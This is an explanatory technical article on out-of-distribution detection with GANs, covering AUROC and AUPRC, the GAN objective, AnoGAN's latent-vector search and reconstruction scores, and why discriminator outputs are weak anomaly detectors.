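# Out-of-distribution detection with GAN reconstruction and discriminator scores, and how it fails

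## Background: unfamiliar inputs, GANs and how detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier with ten categories will put even a picture of something absent from its training data into one of the ten, often with high confidence. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, so that the system can refuse unfamiliar inputs or pass them to a person. One family of detectors takes this score from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce artificial data resembling its training set. These detectors rely on the assumption that a GAN trained only on normal data will reproduce other data poorly.

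An ordinary classifier falls short in baggage screening. Threats are rare at checkpoints, so example images are hard to collect, and the kinds of threat change over time. A classifier trained on guns and knives has no category for a new type of weapon and may well label it harmless. X-ray images of harmless bags are easy to collect, so Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) trained their GAN-based detector, *GANomaly*, on these alone. One UK government dataset they used has 67,672 images of harmless bags and 4,680 of firearms, and firearms are surely far rarer than that at a real airport.

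### OOD, anomaly and novelty detection

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tries to distinguish several names used for nearly the same task. In its scheme, anomaly detection defines what is normal and flags any input that differs. The difference may be in the input's content, such as a new class of object, or only in its surface, such as a defect on a factory part. Normal data is treated as a single group, however many classes it contains. Novelty detection looks only for new classes, usually to study them or extend the model, whereas anomalies are more often errors, fraud or attacks. "OOD detection" is the newest term, dating from 2017. It came from work on classifiers and usually requires the system to sort normal inputs into their correct classes as well as reject foreign ones.

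Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection by the training data. In their usage, anomaly detection must handle uncleaned data, while novelty detection starts from data known to be normal. By that rule, most GAN detectors do novelty detection. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018) describe their image experiments as a novelty detection task, although they titled the paper *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

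The GAN papers mostly use the term "anomaly detection". This makes some sense because a standard GAN uses no class labels, so it models the normal data as a single distribution. In the early applications (retinal scans, network intrusions, baggage), an unusual input also meant disease or trouble, and the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" was still rare. In these papers, "normal" means in-distribution and an "anomaly" is an OOD input.

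### Thresholds, false alarms and two summary figures

A detector of this kind computes an anomaly score A(x) for each input x and flags the input if A(x) exceeds a threshold φ. A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it accepts. Raising φ reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose eight normal inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and two OOD inputs have scores of 8 and 10. A threshold of 7.5 flags both OOD inputs but also raises one false alarm, for the normal input at 9. Raising the threshold to 9.5 removes the false alarm but misses the OOD input at 8.

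Whoever runs the system has to pick a threshold, but researchers who compare detectors usually want a measure that does not depend on one. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold changes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives an easier way to read AUROC. With OOD as the positive class, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an OOD input and a normal one. The OOD input at 10 outscores all eight normal inputs and the one at 8 outscores seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

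AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) approximates the area by average precision, which works down the list from the highest score, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point, and adds up the results. In the example, the input that scores 10 raises recall from 0 to 1/2 at a precision of 1. The input that scores 8 raises recall from 1/2 to 1 at a precision of 2/3, since two of the three inputs flagged by then are OOD. The average precision is 1 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83.

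Now make OOD inputs rarer, as they are in practice, by replacing each normal input with ten that have the same score.

| | 8 normal, 2 OOD | 80 normal, 2 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| AUPRC of random scores (about) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| False alarms when the detector catches both OOD inputs | 1 | 10 |

The AUROC is unchanged, but the person checking the alarms now has ten false ones to get through instead of one. For this reason, Ahmed and Courville refuse to report AUROC at all, arguing that it makes results look too good when anomalies are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mathematically refute the common conclusion that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are unbalanced. They add that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. A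 recent benchmark for reinforcement learning, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and AUPRC as a secondary check.

AUROC seems the safer choice for comparing detectors across experiments with different mixtures of inputs. AUPRC is more informative about a single deployment whose mixture is known, but it means little unless the reader knows the share of positives in the test and which class counts as positive, since some papers treat the normal data as positive. Some papers also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) does this, using tests with one OOD input for every five normal ones. In the ten-input example, catching every OOD input means wrongly flagging one in eight normal inputs, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%.

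### How a GAN works

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and turns it into a data point G(z), for instance an image. The discriminator D takes a data point and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve until the fake notes can't be told from real ones.

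The contest has one objective, which training pushes in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V, \qquad V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]}_{\text{real data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{generated data}}$$

The left-hand term is an average over real data x, whose distribution is p_data, and the right-hand term is an average over random latent vectors z. The left-hand term is high when D gives real data values near 1, and the right-hand term is high when D gives generated data values near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it. Early in training, the generator's outputs are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the right-hand term almost flat and gives G hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which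 has the same fixed point but provides a stronger gradient at the start.

What does the best possible discriminator look like? Hold the generator fixed and write p_G for the distribution of its outputs. A single point x then contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the objective. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

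The optimal discriminator's output, D\*, depends on how probable an image is under the real data relative to the generator, not on how typical the image is. If an image is four times as probable under the real data as under the generator, D\* is 0.8. If it is equally probable under both, D\* is 0.5, whether the image is very ordinary or one in a million.

Putting D\* back into the objective leaves a function of the generator only:

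$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_G)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. So the objective reaches its minimum, −log 4, exactly when the generator's distribution p_G equals the training data distribution p_data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

This result is the main theoretical reason to expect a GAN to learn what normal data is like, but the convergence proof assumes networks of sufficient capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks have a fixed size, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that they lack theoretical guarantees. Training can also fail, for example through mode collapse, where the generator does not produce the full variety of its training data. The derivation also fixes D\* only at points that the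 real data or the generator can produce, a limitation that matters more for OOD detection than for image generation. Where both densities are zero, as they are for a truly foreign input, the formula is 0/0 and the discriminator's output there does not affect the objective.

### No probability and no way back

A GAN defines p_G only implicitly, through the samples it generates, and neither network outputs p_G(x). A detector therefore cannot directly compute p_G(x) for each input and flag the improbable ones, which would be the obvious method if p_G equalled p_data. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated p_G by placing a small Gaussian on each generated sample and adding the Gaussians up, but they warned that this method has high variance and works poorly in high dimensions. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Better sampling-based estimates exist, but Zenati and colleagues point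 out that an accurate one needs many samples and therefore a lot of computation.

The generator also runs in only one direction. It maps a latent vector z to an image G(z) in a single quick pass, but it cannot recover z from a given image x, and there may be no z that produces x. AnoGAN, which *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) describes as the first GAN-based anomaly detector, therefore searches for a suitable z separately for each input.

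Detectors built on such a search depend on two assumptions stated by Salehi and colleagues. The first is that some latent vector produces a close match to any normal input, and the second is that no latent vector does so for an abnormal input. The equality of p_G and p_data supports the first assumption, because a generator that covers the whole training distribution can make something near any member of it. It gives weaker support to the second, because although a generator close to the ideal will rarely produce an abnormal image from a random z, a search can end at a latent vector that random sampling would almost never pick.

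### One-class and leave-one-out tests

Most experiments on these detectors reuse collections of small labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. SVHN has 99,289 colour photographs of house-number digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. None comes with anomalies, so researchers treat certain classes as anomalous.

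In a one-class test, one class of a dataset is treated as normal and the rest as OOD. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this design ubiquitous. Zenati and colleagues ran it on SVHN and CIFAR-10, ten times on each dataset, using a different class as normal each time. They put 80% of the images into a training set and 20% into a test set, set aside a quarter of the training images for validation, and removed all OOD images from the training and validation sets. This leaves about 3,600 training images for each CIFAR-10 run.

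In a leave-one-out test, one class is OOD and all the others together are normal. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, did this with each MNIST digit in turn. They trained on 80% of the normal images and tested on the remaining 20% plus every image of the held-out digit. Akcay and colleagues used the same design on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

AUPRC scores from the two designs are not directly comparable because they depend on the share of test images that are OOD. That share is about 90% in the CIFAR-10 one-class test and roughly 36% in the MNIST leave-one-out test. With OOD as the positive class, an AUPRC of 0.9 would be no better than chance in the one-class test but very good in the leave-one-out test. AUROC does not depend on this share, but not all the leave-one-out experiments report it. For MNIST, *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* reports AUPRC,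 while *GANomaly* reports AUROC.

The more important difference between one-class and leave-one-out tests is what the generator has to learn. In a one-class test it learns to produce a single class, such as ships, and most images from the other classes (frogs, horses, cats) look nothing like a ship. In a leave-one-out test it must learn nine classes without labels to tell them apart, yet still be unable to produce the tenth. The more kinds of image it can produce, the more likely it is to produce something close to the held-out class too.

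*Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation* (Deecke, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of the gap between one-class and leave-one-out results, though it uses a different type of detector, an adapted pretrained network that also trains on auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10, its mean AUROC was 0.988 in the one-class test and 0.947 in the leave-one-out test, so the share of pairs of normal and anomalous images ranked in the wrong order rose from 1.2% to 5.3%. This is one method on one dataset, and a GAN's performance may not drop by the same amount.

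Ahmed and Courville recommend testing detectors by leaving one class out, and discourage the one-class test. They observe that when real applications have a single normal class, the anomalies of interest are usually subtle variations on the same object, whereas a one-class test on CIFAR-10 might treat ships as normal and frogs as anomalies. Baggage screening is closer to the test they recommend, because harmless bags contain clothes, laptops, shoes and many other things that the generator has to learn. Factory inspection and retinal scans are closer to the one-class setting, but their anomalies are much subtler than a change of class.

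Newer OOD benchmarks often treat all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal and other datasets as OOD. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division into "near" OOD sets with similar content, such as CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, and "far" ones, such as MNIST or SVHN. Ahmed and Courville had objected to such tests years earlier. Low-level image statistics are enough to tell SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10's animals, and Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes.

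## The residual score: searching for the closest image the generator can make

AnoGAN and similar detectors search the generator's latent space for the image closest to an input. The distance between the input and the closest image they find is the residual score, s_R, which they use instead of a probability.

### Coverage and exclusion

Of the two assumptions behind the search, call the one about normal inputs coverage and the one about OOD inputs exclusion. Both concern the distance d(x) from an input x to the nearest image the generator can produce:

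$$d(x) = \min_z \|x - G(z)\|$$

Coverage means that d(x) is close to zero for every normal x, and exclusion means that d(x) is well above zero for every OOD x. A detector can still work if both conditions hold only approximately, as long as OOD inputs mostly have larger distances than normal ones.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which uses a GAN to protect image classifiers from deliberately manipulated inputs, cites a proof that the average of d(x) over real data tends to zero during training if both networks have enough capacity and p_G converges to p_data. Real training stops well short of that limit, and a small average can hide a minority of images that the generator reproduces badly. For example, if a generator matches 99% of normal images perfectly and misses the other 1% by a distance of 1, the average is only 0.01.

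Exclusion has no comparable proof. Kimura and Yanagihara (2018), in *Anomaly Detection Using GANs for Visual Inspection in Noisy Training Data*, call exclusion a strong assumption and give two reasons why it fails in practice. Collections of "normal" images nearly always contain a few defective pixels, which the generator learns as normal features. Even MNIST has some malformed digits. The generator may also lack the capacity or the training data to learn the mapping from latent vectors to images properly.

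Kimura and Yanagihara also tested AnoGAN on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.956 with one category as normal, 0.915 with three, and 0.887 with five. The drop may be due to weaker exclusion, but it could also be due to worse coverage, because a generator is harder to train on more categories.

### AnoGAN's search

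Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, built AnoGAN to find signs of disease in retinal scans without labelled examples of the disease. They adapted its search from a method for filling in missing parts of photographs. It works as follows:

1. Train a GAN on normal images only, then freeze the weights of both networks.
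2. For a new image x, draw a random latent vector z₁ from the distribution used in training, and generate the image G(z₁).
3. Compute a loss that measures how poorly G(z₁) matches x, and the gradient of this loss with respect to each component of z₁.
4. Move z₁ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which gives z₂.
5. Repeat for 500 steps in all, then take the final loss as the anomaly score of x.

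The search uses such gradients to change only the latent vector. The network's weights, which gradients normally adjust during training, stay fixed. The search depends on a smooth latent space, in which neighbouring vectors produce similar images, so the gradient indicates which small changes to the vector will improve the match.

The loss has two parts. The residual loss adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of x and those of the generated image:

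$$s_R = \sum |x - G(z)|$$

The other part makes the same comparison between discriminator features. If f(x) stands for the activations that x causes in an intermediate layer of the discriminator, then

$$s_D = \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

Schlegl and colleagues preferred these activations to the discriminator's single real-or-fake output because they carry richer information about the image. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the two parts at the end of the search:

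$$A(x) = (1 - \lambda)\, s_R + \lambda\, s_D, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

They had settled on λ = 0.1 in earlier experiments with a dataset of faces.

Suppose a normal input ends the search with s_R = 0.02 and s_D = 0.1. Its score is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028. An OOD input with s_R = 0.8 and s_D = 2.0 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.92, about 33 times as much. Although the discriminator term has a weight of 10%, it makes up 36% of the normal input's score and 22% of the OOD input's because its raw values are larger.

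λ is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the two sums, which depend on the number of pixels and features and on whether the code adds or averages the errors. For example, an average error of 0.02 per pixel adds up to about 82 over a 64 × 64 image. A λ that suits one network or image size may not suit another.

The score is also hard to interpret because, as Di Mattia and colleagues point out, it has no upper bound and is not a probability. A score of 82 is uninformative without knowing the typical scores for normal inputs. *Evaluating GAN-LSTM for Smart Meter Anomaly Detection in Power Systems* (2026), which applies an AnoGAN-style search to windows of electricity readings, picks the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data. This requires some labelled anomalies, although training does not. The study otherwise follows the 2017 method closely, with the same two-part score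 and λ = 0.1, but stops the search after 300 steps.

Subtracting the generated image that the search finds from the input, pixel by pixel, also gives a map of where the two differ. A doctor can use the map to see what triggered an alarm.

### The retinal-scan experiment

Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. They used 270 scan volumes from healthy subjects, chosen because they contained no retinal fluid. They flattened the retina to even out differences in its shape, then trained the GAN on a million 64 × 64 pixel patches cut from random positions.

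The test set had 8,192 patches from 20 new cases, ten healthy and ten with retinal fluid, which builds up in several common eye diseases, including age-related macular degeneration. Retina specialists marked the fluid by hand, and a patch counted as anomalous if it contained at least one marked pixel. The GAN had no access to these labels.

The experiment compared AnoGAN with three alternatives. The first used the same trained GAN but the older discriminator loss from the photograph-filling method, which steers the search towards images that the discriminator scores as real. The second was an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained with a discriminator and compresses and rebuilds each image in a single pass. The third skipped the search and used only the discriminator's output for the patch.

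| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Same GAN, older discriminator loss | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Discriminator output alone | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Sensitivity is the share of fluid patches that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other patches that it accepts. Both figures are for the threshold that maximises their sum, where AnoGAN missed 27% of the fluid patches and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

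Both detectors that used the search clearly outperformed the two that did not. The autoencoder tended to adapt to anomalous images and reproduce them too, when it should have reproduced only normal ones. The two searching detectors were nearly tied. The one with the older loss caught slightly more fluid but raised more false alarms, and a difference of 0.01 in AUROC is weak evidence when all the patches come from 20 cases. Schlegl and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the residual score, which both detectors share. They conclude that the residual loss alone already gives good results and that their discriminator features add a slight improvement. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018), which used a GAN variant that trains more stably, similarly found that the discriminator was weak at detecting anomalies, while the generator seemed useful.

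An AUROC of 0.89 was a good start for a method trained without any examples of disease, but the test differs from clinical use in several ways. AnoGAN's precision of 0.88, combined with its sensitivity and specificity, implies that about 53% of the test patches contained fluid. If only 1% did, the same detector would have a precision of about 6%, or roughly 15 false alarms for each correct one. The threshold was also chosen using the test results, which slightly inflates the figures that depend on it.

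Some of the patches counted as false alarms may have shown real disease. AnoGAN also picked out small bright spots called hyperreflective foci, another sign of retinal disease, which the specialists had not marked. A patch with these spots but no fluid counted as normal, so flagging it counted as an error. Schlegl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Fluid is also one of the easier signs to find, because it appears on OCT as dark pockets in brighter tissue, which produces a large pixel difference. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AnoGAN, reviewed the field nine years later in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026). They found that retinal anomaly detectors of all types still work best on signs with strong contrast and sharp boundaries, and have difficulty with subtler ones.

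### How the search goes wrong

The distance d(x) depends only on the generator and the input. A detector uses the distance its search finds, which can be larger than d(x) but never smaller. A poor search can therefore give a normal input a high score and cause a false alarm, even if the generator can reproduce the input perfectly. On an OOD input, a poor search does no harm because it can only raise the score.

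A toy generator turns a single latent number z, between −1 and 1, into a two-pixel image with the values cos(150° × z) and sin(150° × z). As z goes from −1 to 1, the image moves along 300° of a circle of radius 1, leaving a gap of 60°.

Suppose the input is the image at one end of this arc, made by z = 1. A search that starts at z = 0.3 moves up to z = 1 and finds a perfect match. A search that starts at z = −0.5 goes the other way, because moving toward z = −1 reduces the straight-line distance to the input across the gap. It stops at z = −1, the other end of the arc, at a distance of 1 from the input. This is a local minimum, because any small step back along the arc makes the match worse. Every search that starts below z = −0.2 ends there, which is 40% of possible starts.

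Letting z leave its range would fix this false alarm, because the search could continue past −1 to z = −1.4, where the toy generator makes exactly the right image. But the search could then also find close matches for OOD images. An OOD image in the middle of the gap is at least 0.52 away from anything the generator makes within the range, while z = 1.2 reproduces it perfectly. Training never used z = 1.2, so nothing in training discouraged the generator from making that image.

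Real generators have many more latent numbers, often about 100, which makes it harder to see where a search gets stuck. In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lipton and Tripathi (2017) tested the search on images whose latent vectors they already knew. They generated 1,000 images from vectors of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, using a DCGAN, the convolutional design that AnoGAN also uses. Then they searched for each vector from a random start.

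With no limit on the range, the search recovered 98% of the vectors to within the strictest tolerance. Clipping, which changes any number below −1 to −1 and any number above 1 to 1, raised this to 98.4%. In the remaining failures, some numbers were stuck at −1 or 1, as in the toy example. Lipton and Tripathi then used what they call stochastic clipping, which replaces each out-of-range number with a random one from the allowed range, and recovered all 1,000 vectors. In the toy example, a search that went below −1 would restart at a random point, with a 60% chance of landing on the right side.

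Many GANs draw their latent vectors from a Gaussian, which has no hard limits to clip at. *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that the search again gets stuck after unlucky starts, and adapts clipping by redrawing components that fall outside the usual range. The vector as a whole can also drift away from the training distribution. Nearly all vectors of 100 standard Gaussian numbers have a length between 8 and 12, so a search that ends at a length of 20 has found an image in a region of the latent space that was almost never sampled during training.

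The perfect recovery also took 100,000 updates per image, 200 times as many as AnoGAN makes. *Gradient-based deterministic inversion of geophysical data with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) used 10,000 on a generator of geological images, and runs from some starting points failed to recover the image. Other runs recovered the image but ended at a different latent vector, which does not harm detection because the score depends only on the image.

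### What restarts reveal

The simplest way to check a search is to repeat it from other starting points and keep the best result. If the distance falls sharply, the first search missed a closer image. If it stays high from every starting point, the generator probably cannot make the image.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, measured how much restarts help. They ran the search on training images, real images held out from training, and images the generator had made. The generated images are a good control because a perfect latent vector exists for each, so any large remaining error comes from the search. They counted a search as successful if the mean squared error per pixel fell below 0.1.

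| Generator and search | Training images | Held-out images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESCH, one start | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| MESCH, ten starts | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| DC-CONV, one start | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| PGGAN, one start | 97% | 96% | 95% |

With the generator that Webster and colleagues label MESCH, a single search failed on about a third of all images, including images the generator itself had produced. A detector that relied on one start would give many normal inputs a high score just because the starting point was unlucky. Ten starts cut the failure rate to between 1% and 4%. If every start had the same independent 68% chance of success, all ten would fail for only about one image in 90,000, so a few images must be hard to reach from almost any starting point.

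With DC-CONV, by contrast, the search needed only one start for every generated image but failed on 18% of the real ones. The more likely explanation is that this generator cannot make those images, though real images may be harder to search for.

The same comparison shows a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where a DCGAN trained on that dataset had a median error of 0.0013 on its own images and 0.229 on real training images. The search recovered generated images almost perfectly, but the generator could not make a typical image from its own training set. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, with median errors of 0.007 on generated images and 0.030 on training images.

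Webster and colleagues found no significant difference between errors on training and held-out images in any of the pure GANs they tested. This suggests that normal inputs will score about the same whether or not the GAN trained on them, which helps detection. Their evidence on exclusion is less clear. Slightly distorting the training images raised the median error by 15% to 40% for three generators of faces, as exclusion requires, but lowered it by 8% for a generator of towers.

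Restarts do not fix every failed search. One generator trained on photographs of bedrooms failed to reproduce any of its own images exactly, and Webster and colleagues suspect that its latent space has many local minima. In other cases the starting point hardly matters. *Anomaly detection in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy images with generative adversarial networks* (2021) used an encoder, a network that estimates the latent vector directly, to give the search a better starting point. This saved time but did not significantly change the final reconstructions. Running the search on a few hundred generated images before any real input arrives would show which case applies to a given generator.

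### How much searching is enough

Restarts matter for detection as well as reconstruction. Samangouei and colleagues used the squared distance between an image and its reconstruction to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, detection worked best with many gradient steps and many restarts. The number of restarts greatly affected both false alarms and detections.

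More searching can also make results worse. In the same work, the reconstruction was mainly meant to remove the alterations before the classifier received the image. Extra search steps kept improving accuracy on unaltered images, but beyond a certain number they reduced it on altered ones, because the reconstruction began to retain some of the alteration. A short search limits how much of an abnormal input the generator can copy, which partly makes up for weak exclusion.

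*Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) found something similar when it refined an encoder's estimate with a search. The refinement often improved the reconstructions greatly, but it also improved them for anomalies. Detection did not differ significantly and often got slightly worse. Extra search helps as long as it lowers the scores of normal inputs more than those of OOD inputs, and finding out whether it does requires testing on both.

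The search is also slow. In the 2023 study, AnoGAN took between 5 and 30 seconds per sample on an ordinary processor, so a test set of 8,192 patches, like the retinal one, would take between 11 and 68 hours with a single start per patch, and ten times as long with ten. The encoder-based detectors in the same study took less than 2 milliseconds per sample. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a recent survey, also describes AnoGAN's search as slow and computationally demanding, and AnoGAN's successor, f-AnoGAN, replaced the search with an encoder.

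## The discrimination score: what the discriminator can and cannot tell

A GAN's discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, so it may also help detect unfamiliar images. AnoGAN gives the discriminator a weight of 10% in its anomaly score, while other detectors rely on it for most or all of the score. Whether the discriminator helps depends on which part of it the score uses.

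### Three versions of the score

The simplest version takes the discriminator's output for the input itself:

$$s_D(x) = -\log D(x)$$

The score is 0 if D(x), the discriminator's estimated probability that x is real, is 1. It rises to 0.69 if D(x) is 0.5 and to 3.0 if D(x) is 0.05. It needs no search or reconstruction. A score of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the retinal patches, compared with 0.89 for the full AnoGAN.

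Another version takes the output for the reconstruction, where z is the latent vector that the search finds:

$$s_D(x) = -\log D(G(z))$$

This is the older loss from the inpainting method. It is a weak anomaly score because the input affects it only through z. If the search for an OOD input ends at a realistic normal image, the score is low even if that image looks nothing like the input. Schlegl and colleagues found that this version did worse than feature matching when each was used alone, but that the two performed nearly equally when the residual score was added to each.

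AnoGAN's own score uses feature matching, the distance Σ|f(x) − f(G(z))| between the discriminator's activations for the input x and for its reconstruction G(z), often in the last layer before the output. Schlegl and colleagues took the idea from a technique for stabilising GAN training, in which the generator learns to match the features of real images instead of maximising the discriminator's output. They used the comparison only in the search for z and in the score, not in training.

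### The case against the raw output

If the generator matches the training distribution perfectly, the optimal discriminator's output D\* is 1/2 for every normal image, so the raw-output score is 0.69 for all of them. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati et al., 2018) gives this as the reason its detector, ALAD, avoids the output.

A discriminator whose score is constant on normal data can still detect OOD inputs if they reliably score higher. The GAN objective does not ensure this, because it leaves D unconstrained where neither real nor generated data occur, which is where most OOD inputs lie. If D is exactly 0.5 on every normal input, the AUROC is the share of OOD inputs for which D is below 0.5. If that share is half, the detector is no better than chance.

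With an imperfect generator, the optimal output, p_data / (p_data + p_G), does carry information, but much of it is about the generator's mistakes:

| Image | D\* |
|---|---|
| Normal, generated as often as it should be | 0.5 |
| Normal, generated four times too often | 0.2 |
| Normal, almost never generated | close to 1 |
| OOD, sometimes generated | 0 |
| OOD, never generated | undefined |

The optimal discriminator scores a normal image as more suspicious if the generator makes it too often than if it makes it at the right rate. But it also fully rejects an OOD image that the generator sometimes makes. The residual score would miss that image because the generator can reproduce it, so in principle the raw discriminator output compensates for this weakness.

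*Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* quotes Ian Goodfellow's 2017 answer to a question about outlier detection: "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator separates real data only from the generator's output. Goodfellow thought it would probably help detect anomalies only if the generator could be made to produce samples that resemble them.

The same paper tested the idea with a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the discriminator with a critic that outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability. Training raises the critic's output on real data and lowers it on generated data, subject to a limit on how steeply the output can change. On 100,000 points from seven clusters in a plane, the critic looked useful for flagging points outside the clusters. On MNIST, with 0 as the held-out digit, its output did not separate the zeros from the other digits.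 Searching the generator worked better, and gave more than half of the zeros clearly larger reconstruction errors than the other digits.

The paper suggests that the number of dimensions may be the cause, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a point in the plane has two coordinates. That seems plausible. Training shapes the critic where generated points fall, and a few stray points can cover much of the space between clusters in two dimensions but almost none of it in 784.

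### Real discriminators and memorisation

Real training, however, never reaches the ideal. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator only once per generator update, because fully optimising it each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. The discriminator can therefore still hold useful information when training stops, and the 0.72 on retinal patches is well above chance.

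But a discriminator can also separate real from generated images by memorising its training set. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021), which reuses the discriminator of an image-segmentation system, gives examples of two ways training can end. The discriminator may give every image a score midway between the "real" and "fake" labels, as the theory predicts, or it may label the real images it trained on as real but new real images as fake.

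*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the image generator BigGAN, also found that the discriminator overfits. According to a passage quoted in an online discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, the discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of their training images as real, but only 50% to 55% of held-out real images, regardless of the regularisation used.

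This is a serious problem for OOD detection, because the normal inputs a detector receives in use are always new. With a cut-off at D = 0.5, these discriminators would wrongly flag 45% to 50% of those inputs. The AUROC could still be good if OOD images scored even lower, but the test included no OOD images.

According to the discussion, pure memorisation should push accuracy on new images towards 0%, not 50%. The explanation tentatively offered there is that the discriminator behaves arbitrarily on anything unlike its training images or the generator's output. If so, its raw output is unreliable even for inputs close to the training data.

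### What features keep and the output discards

The discriminator's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, which a sigmoid maps to a value between 0 and 1. The sum discards information. Suppose the layer has two activations with weights 1 and −1. An input with activations (3, 1) and a reconstruction with activations (7, 5) both give a sum of 2 and an output of 0.88. They are scored as equally real, although the feature-matching distance between them is |3 − 7| + |1 − 5| = 8.

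Two images with different discriminator outputs must also have different activations in the layer used for feature matching. Images with the same output can differ there too, so feature matching can work even when the output is 1/2 for every image. The theory doesn't guarantee that these differences relate to what makes an image normal, so this needs testing. Schlegl and colleagues projected the features of their discriminator's last convolutional layer onto a two-dimensional map, which suggested that the features distinguish healthy patches from diseased ones.

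### Why an OOD input should differ from its reconstruction

Han, Chen and Liu (2020) offer an explanation of why feature matching works in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*. In the detectors they consider, an encoder compresses the input and the generator rebuilds it. The encoder has learned only the common patterns of normal data, so whatever makes an OOD input unusual tends to get lost, and the reconstruction looks normal. The discriminator then gives the input and its reconstruction very different outputs, so their activations in its last hidden layer differ too. A normal input closely resembles its reconstruction, so their activations are nearly the same.

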